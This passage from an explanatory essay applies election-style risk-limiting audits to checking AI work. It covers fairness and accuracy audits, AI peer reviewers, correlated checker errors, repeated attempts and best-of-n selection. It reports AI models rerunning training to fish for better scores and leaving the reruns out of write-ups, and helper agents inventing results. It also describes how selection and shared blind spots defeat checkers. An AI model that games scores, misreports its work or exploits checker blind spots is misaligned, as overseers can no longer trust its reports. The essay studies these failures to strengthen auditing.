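The result shows that the two GPT-4 versions were almost tied, not that either vote was a mistake. There is also nothing to check the votes against, since each vote records what one user preferred at the time. Even if an original record existed, an auditor would have to draw 78 percent of all the votes to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those two. It would be more sensible to report a tie.

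### Auditing claims about AI systems

Some conclusions about AI systems are already averages, and researchers have tested them with the same betting methods that election auditors use. *Algorithmic Auditing under Data Access Mandates*, a 2025 Princeton undergraduate thesis, presents a risk-limiting audit for the four-fifths rule, which requires the share of applicants selected from any group to be at least 80 percent of the share selected from the most successful group. If software recommends 50 percent of one group and 42 percent of another, the ratio is 84 percent and the software passes. Written in terms of averages, the rule requires the second rate minus 0.8 times the first to be at least zero, and here it is 2 percentage points.

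The audits detected every violation in employment data collected for a New York City law. When there were several groups, they had to sample 66 percent of the data on average to confirm that the software followed the rule. That is a modest reduction in checking compared with an election audit, probably because some datasets were small or some ratios were close to 80 percent. Passing shows only that the software meets this one rule, not that it picks the right people within each group.

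A high average accuracy can hide a serious weakness in one group of cases. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time overall, but only 58 percent in its worst category. It passes if the outcome being audited is "average accuracy is above 83 percent", but fails if the outcome is "accuracy is at least 83 percent in every sizable group of cases".

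To test the second claim, the auditor looks for a weak category, draws a case from it at random and bets that the system will get it wrong. The auditor can switch categories at any time based on earlier results. Suppose the auditor already suspects the worst category and bets on an accuracy of 58 percent. Each right answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.58/0.83, or about 0.7, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.42/0.17, or about 2.5. If the suspicion is correct, the wealth should reach $20 after about 20 cases. An auditor who has to find the weak category during the test needs more cases.

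In an election audit, the 5 percent limit applies to the chance of approving a wrong winner. The starting assumption in this test is that the system is sound, so the limit applies instead to the chance of reporting a weakness that doesn't exist. A hospital deciding whether to use the system would probably worry more about missing a real weakness.

Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second test, which can pass the system. It assumes that the auditor's search will find a weak group within a set number of draws, and it passes the system if the evidence turns against that assumption. The researchers prove that no valid version of this test can do better than chance before the auditor has used all those draws. Even then, a pass means only that this search failed to settle on a weak group. In simulations, auditors with poor search strategies often passed systems that did have one. A pass shows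 that the system is sound everywhere only if the auditor is certain to find a weak group eventually whenever one exists, and only as the number of draws grows without limit, so an auditor limited to 50 cases does not get that guarantee.

### Errors that rereading the records can't find

Suppose that in the drug study with 50,000 patient records, half the patients took the drug, and 60 percent of them recovered, compared with 50 percent of the others. Doctors could reread a sample of the files and confirm that the recovery rate was higher among those who took the drug.

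The drug might be useless even if all 50,000 labels are right. Suppose 70 percent of younger patients and 40 percent of older ones recover, whether or not they take it. If two-thirds of the patients who took the drug were younger, 60 percent of that group would recover. If one-third of the others were younger, 50 percent of them would recover. The difference would come entirely from age.

Statisticians can calculate how large a hidden difference between the groups would have to be to explain a result away, which is a little like the margin in an election. But no sample of the recovery labels can show how large the hidden difference is. Somebody has to know how doctors decided who got the drug and judge whether that decision could be related to recovery. Assigning the drug at random would largely remove the problem, but the researchers have to do that before the study starts.

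#### Mistakes in the calculation

A bug that affects every record can be very easy or impossible to find by sampling, depending on where it occurs. If the AI system labels every patient as recovered, checking the first few files will expose the error. If the labels are right but the program swaps the two groups when it compares them, every file will match its label, but the study's conclusion will be reversed.

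Repeating a calculation in full usually takes few resources. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* (Udell, 2026) describes how AI agents examined papers in optimization, the mathematics of finding the best choice. The agents rebuilt experiments, ran the released code and compared the results with the papers' claims. They flagged 1,105 possible problems across 50 audits, which took about 40 minutes each. Experts and the original authors have yet to judge how many of these problems are real.

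The errors in these examples differ greatly in how much they affect the papers' conclusions. In one paper, a wrong sample count made every confidence interval 41 percent too wide, so the results were more certain than the paper suggested. Another claimed a method was 2.5 times as fast as an alternative, but the released timings showed it was only 1.32 times as fast. The method is still faster, though perhaps not by enough to be worth adopting. A third tested a method for filling in missing data only on the entries used to fit it. Only this last error removes the reason to believe a paper's main claim, so counting all three equally would be misleading.

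#### Leaving out the failures

A conclusion can also mislead even when every number in it is accurate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two AI models to invent a training method and compared the results with a recent human method that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

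Both models repeated almost identical training runs, so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described new methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue.

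An auditor who compared the reported scores with the saved results would have found that they matched. Finding the problem requires a complete list of the runs, just as an election audit needs a complete list of ballots. The computing system could keep that list automatically, provided the AI model couldn't edit it. The auditor could then see how many attempts were made to get the reported score, and could test the final method again on fresh runs.

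#### Drawing too much from honest results

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, including an extension, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and separate computing power for experiments. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and firmly rejected both.

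The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents supplied a script that reproduced every result. Some helper agents did invent or misreport results in five instances, but the main agent caught each one before it reached the final paper.

One question was how to detect when new data differs from the data a model is suited to. The agent tried six measurements of the model's internal workings, found that none helped, and argued that no such measurement could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". Rerunning all six experiments perfectly would not have fixed the argument, because its conclusion also covered measurements the agent had never tried.

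The other paper tested whether training a model on one personality trait affects its other traits. The reviewer objected that the agent had picked the traits by hand and given little reason for its choice of training data. AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections during the project. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better experiment.

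Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the weaknesses they described are visible in the papers, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Newer models may do better.

In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. In Owen and Bye's experiment, it inflated its score and left out the reruns. This may be because Owen and Bye gave it a score to beat, while a research paper can report that an idea failed. If so, auditors should be especially careful with conclusions of the form "our method improves the score by 3 percent", even though these look the easiest to check.

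### Linking each claim to what was checked

Checking a research conclusion therefore takes more than one method, and it is easy to lose track of which parts someone has checked. To help with this, *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes the claim in a paper, the artefact that a computer runs to test it, and the resulting verdict. For the bypass, the claim might be "residents oppose the road", the artefact a script that counts labelled comments, and the verdict 54 percent. A reliable program can guarantee that the verdict is right for the artefact, but not that the artefact tests the claim. This script doesn't, because it counts comments and the claim is about residents.

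The procedure fixes the list of claims before any program runs, so that nobody can quietly replace a hard claim with an easier one. Several programs then test each claim. The AI system has to write the test for each program from the claim's original wording, because translating an earlier test might repeat any misunderstanding in it. The system next describes in plain words what each test does, an auditor compares that description with the claim, and a person settles any ambiguity.

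In one example, the claim was that the maximum of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is true if 0.37 is a rounded figure and false if it is exact. The system tested both readings and left the choice to the author.

In the drug study, the same approach uses sampling to check the recovery labels, with doctors rereading a random sample of patient files. The risk limit covers only this check. A computer can repeat the whole calculation, and the hospitals can supply a full list of patients. A statistician has to read the entire study plan and decide whether a higher recovery rate among patients who took the drug is good evidence that the drug caused it.

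Eigner and colleagues have not yet measured how well their framework works. They ran only the mathematical version, on two short claims, and did not run the final audit on that example. The same AI system writes all the tests and the plain-language descriptions, so it could misread a claim the same way each time. They suggest having a different model or a person repeat the audit on a sample of the claims.

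## Imperfect checkers, repeated attempts and producers that expect an audit

When an auditor rereads a ballot by hand, the reading counts as the truth. This is usually safe because a person can see which name the voter marked. Checking AI work is harder, and a checker can examine an error without noticing it.

Suppose the AI system that read the 10,000 comments on the bypass had reported 55 percent against the road, a margin of 10 points. At a 5 percent risk limit, a comparison audit could stop after 61 comments if the reader found no errors. But suppose the reader notices each wrong label only 70 percent of the time and otherwise accepts it. If opponents weren't really a majority, at least 500 supporters' comments, or 5 percent of the total, must have the wrong label. A perfect reader would have a 4.4 percent chance of finding no errors in 61 draws, but this reader would have an 11 percent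 chance, more than twice the risk limit.

The auditor can correct for this by treating the margin as smaller than it is. If d is the chance of noticing an error, the reader sees on average only a fraction d of the net error. A wrong outcome then shows up in the sample as a net error of at least dμ instead of μ, so the auditor puts dμ into the stopping rule. With d at 0.7, the audit tests a 7-point margin and needs 88 comments. The table gives the sample sizes when the reader finds no errors:

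| Chance of noticing an error | Checks at a 10-point margin | Checks at a 4-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61 | 155 |
| 70% | 88 | 221 |
| 50% | 124 | 310 |
| 30% | 207 | 518 |

This correction assumes that the reader notices errors in both directions equally often. A reader who is better at spotting opponents labelled as supporters would make the finding look stronger than it is. The auditor can prevent this by not counting errors that went against the finding as evidence for it. A reader who wrongly reports that a label exaggerates the opposition creates more work but does not increase the risk of accepting a false finding.

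If two people read every comment and their lapses were independent, d would rise to 91 percent. The audit would then need 67 comments, but reading each one twice would take 134 readings, so having one person read 88 comments would be less work.

Extra readers are more useful in a full check. Suppose supporters really lead by 5,050 to 4,950, but 550 of their comments are labeled as opposing. One person reading all 10,000 comments would find about 385 of these errors, and the corrected count would still show opponents ahead, by 5,115 to 4,885. Three independent readers would find about 535 and get the right answer. Similarly, one person reading all 200 steps of a proof still has a 30 percent chance of missing its one false step. Three independent readers would reduce that chance to 2.7 percent.

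### How many errors reviewers notice

Researchers have planted errors in scientific papers to measure how many reviewers catch. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three papers, each with nine major planted errors, to 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a medical journal. Reviewers found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine on average, and training helped only slightly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes another trial, in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68 percent didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that only one of 79 human reviews at a machine learning conference identified a planted flaw.

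These reviewers had to judge whole papers. Someone comparing one comment with its label should do much better, so an auditor needs a detection rate for the task at hand. Instructions can also change the rate a lot. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested two older AI models on 145 planted errors. The models found 12.1 percent when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2 percent when told to cross-check the paper's claims.

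Newer AI reviewers find a larger share of planted errors than the people in these trials did, though on different papers:

- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 and the worst found 30.
- Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used papers from eight fields. The best system found 71.6 percent of the errors.
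- Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers. The best system found 71 percent in astrophysics, and a different one found 81 percent in machine learning.
- Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one flaw in each of 200 articles from leading journals. Four models found between 17 and 60.5 percent.

Litvak ran the systems between March and June 2026, so current models may do better.

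Planted errors may also differ from real ones. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) tested models on 245 papers whose authors had withdrawn them and explained what was wrong. Allowed to list up to five problems per paper, the best model included the error the authors had reported 71 percent of the time. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of 29 errors in retracted mathematics and computer science papers. These errors are closer to what an outcome-focused audit needs to catch, because they were serious enough to lead to a withdrawal or retraction.

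There is also evidence that AI reviews are better than human ones overall. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts on 124 papers. Both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred the AI reviews, which made about a third as many incorrect claims. These results are a good reason to use AI reviewers, but they don't give an auditor a value for d.

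Auditors can estimate d by mixing known errors into the items they send to the checker. If the checker finds 80 of 100, they can be 95 percent confident that d is at least 72 percent for errors of that kind. The 5 percent chance that this estimate is too high adds to the risk of the audit. To keep the total at 5 percent, they could allow 2.5 percent each for the estimate and the audit.

### Errors that the producer and checker share

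A detection rate of 70 percent could mean that the checker has a 70 percent chance of noticing any given error, or that it always notices some kinds of error and never notices others. A larger sample helps only in the first case.

Suppose again that the AI system mislabels supporters who list the objections to the road first. If the reader is a second AI system that makes the same mistake, it would approve all of these labels, so d is zero for those comments. Even a full check of all 10,000 comments would then confirm the wrong majority.

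AI reviewers miss many of the same errors. The six models in Nguyen and colleagues' best system each found between 33 and 72 percent of the planted errors. Together they found 83.3 percent, but they would have found over 99 percent if their misses had been independent. Some errors are probably hard for every reviewer, but shared misses are a problem for the auditor whatever their cause.

Litvak pooled the results from all the systems, which together found 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported everything they measured. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were also the hardest errors for people to notice, so replacing an AI checker with a human one may not help. A checklist might help, because a question such as "does the paper state that it reports every measure?" gives the checker something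 definite to look for.

#### Why more AI checkers add so little

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), researchers had nine AI models classify the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. If k models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, together they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.39, so nine models were worth 2.2 votes. Any number of similar models would be worth at most 1/φ, or 2.6.

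A common suggestion is to use a checker from a different company or model family. The producer's own model is certainly a poor choice. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, all six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. But changing the family may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they separately accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, that rate is

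p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If p₁ and p₂ are both 30 percent, two independent checkers would both accept 9 percent of false claims. Using simple classifiers that read each model's judgement from its internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. With these correlations, the formula gives 16.6 and 14.5 percent, so using models from different families provides only a small part of the benefit of independence. In the study's own data, the rate was 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. With a different kind of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

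They also propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The auditor asks both checkers about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both checkers accept both claims, they share an error. The test misses a shared error if both checkers accept only "61 is larger than 72", because those answers are as consistent as the correct ones.

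Giving the checker new information looks more promising than adding another model. In astrophysics, Zubeldia and colleagues found that a system that had to retrieve the cited papers caught 47 percent of the planted citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27 percent. With the same instructions, Claude found 91 percent of numerical errors when it could run code and 79 percent when it couldn't. Retrieving papers gave no advantage in machine learning, possibly because the models' training already covered that literature. For the bypass, the equivalent would be to ask some of the commenters what they meant.

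### Trying again until something passes

An AI system whose work fails an audit can produce another version in minutes, whereas a county does not repeat an election when the audit doesn't confirm the result.

Suppose each version is wrong and has a 5 percent chance of passing its audit. If the audits are independent, the chance that at least one of fourteen versions passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51 percent.

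Each of these audits respects its risk limit, but someone who sees only the accepted version might think it had a 5 percent chance of getting through if it was wrong.

The best remedy, where possible, is to follow a failed audit with a full check. If the audit of the comments is inconclusive, the town has reliable readers go through all 10,000 and publishes their count. The AI system doesn't get another attempt, so the 5 percent limit applies to the whole process. This doesn't work for a proof or a program, because the producer can always submit a new version after a failure.

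In those cases, the auditor can split the risk limit across the attempts. If there are at most fourteen, each gets a limit of 5 percent divided by 14, or about 0.36 percent. The chance that any wrong version passes is then at most 5 percent, even if the versions share mistakes, because it can't exceed the sum of the chances for each attempt. At a 10-point margin, a comparison audit that finds no errors needs 115 checks per attempt instead of 61.

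If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, attempt k can have a risk limit of α/(k(k + 1)). With α at 5 percent, the first attempt gets 2.5 percent, the second 0.83 percent and the third 0.42 percent, and the limits never add up to more than 5 percent. The first audit needs 75 checks, the second 98 and the fourteenth 170.

Splitting the risk limit across attempts requires an accurate log of every attempt, like the list of training runs that a computing system could keep. The log should also record changes to the question. If an AI system fails to show that a drug helps patients in general and then reports that it helps women over 60, the second conclusion counts as another attempt to find a publishable result.

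#### Selecting before the audit

Producers can also generate many versions and submit only the best. This doesn't raise the risk by itself. The risk limit holds for any reported result, so a single audit with a fresh random draw and a reliable checker still has at most a 5 percent chance of accepting a wrong conclusion, even if the producer picked it from a thousand. (The audit still won't reveal whether a good score was luck, which was the problem with the repeated training runs in Owen and Bye's experiment.)

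Selection becomes a problem when the checker consistently misses certain flaws and the producer uses the same checker to choose what to submit, even if nobody intends to evade the checker. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 wrong proofs, and the checker always detects the flaw in 700 of them and never detects it in the other 300. Its detection rate is 70 percent. But after the producer discards every proof that the checker rejects, only those 300 are left, and the detection rate for them is zero.

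Fitas (2026), in *The geometry of AI validation*, studied this kind of selection, called best-of-n, in which a system generates n candidates, scores them and outputs the one with the highest score. In one dataset, AI models wrote programs for 164 tasks, and each program's score was the share of AI-written tests it passed. Separate tests showed whether the program was correct. For the smaller of two models, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 programs instead of a random one raised the average success rate from 54 to 72 percent. But the success rate fell on ten tasks, in one case by 72 percentage points. On those tasks, wrong programs tended to score higher than correct ones.

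Checking the system's output at a small n is a poor guide to its output at a large n. Fitas calculated that even knowing the smaller model's exact average success rate for every n from 1 to 8 would not rule out either 19 percent or 99 percent at n = 100. The winner comes from the top 1 percent of scores only 8 percent of the time when n is 8, but 63 percent of the time when n is 100, so an audit of the small search rarely examines these high-scoring candidates.

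Fitas's solution is to check high-scoring candidates more often and then reweight the results, much as financial auditors do with large transactions. The number of correctness checks needed grows only with the logarithm of n, although the system still has to generate and score many candidates. In simulated audits with 500 checks, the largest error in the estimated success rates for n from 1 to 100 stayed within 6 percentage points in 95 percent of runs, compared with 14 points when every candidate was equally likely to be checked. The method assumes that candidates are independent and that the scoring doesn't change. It estimates an average success rate, so it doesn't limit the risk of accepting any particular program.

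### Producers that know the rules

A producer may know exactly how the audit works. An AI system might also have learned from the results of past audits to do its best work where auditors usually look, even without any plan to deceive them.

A risk-limiting audit can publish its whole procedure in advance, as long as nobody can predict the random draw and the producer commits to the work before the draw. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 comments have the wrong label. Each draw has a 5 percent chance of hitting one of them, whether the errors are all at the end of the list, spread evenly or arranged by someone who has studied the audit. In each case, a perfect reader who checks 61 randomly drawn comments has a 4.4 percent chance of missing every error.

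This calculation no longer applies if the auditor always reads the first 61 comments. Whether the audit finds anything then depends entirely on where the errors are, and 61 correct labels at the start of the list are not reliable evidence about the other 9,939. Reusing an old sample has the same weakness. When a producer revises work after a failed audit, checking the same items again may show only that the producer corrected those items, so each new version needs a new random sample.

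Auditors can make items that seem suspicious more likely to be drawn, as in a financial audit, or check them in addition to the random sample. If auditors find nothing wrong in these extra checks, that shouldn't count as evidence for the outcome, but a serious error can be a reason to go straight to a full check.

Random selection protects against errors wherever they are placed, but only if the checker can recognise them. The auditor can't assume a typical mixture of errors, so the calculation has to use the lowest detection rate among the kinds of error that could change the outcome. In the astrophysics papers, the best system in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues found 71 percent of errors overall but only 47 percent of citation errors. If those rates applied to an audit with a 10-point margin, the auditor would need 132 checks based on the rate for citation errors, compared with 87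 based on the overall rate. If the checker never notices some kind of error, the auditor needs a different checker for it.
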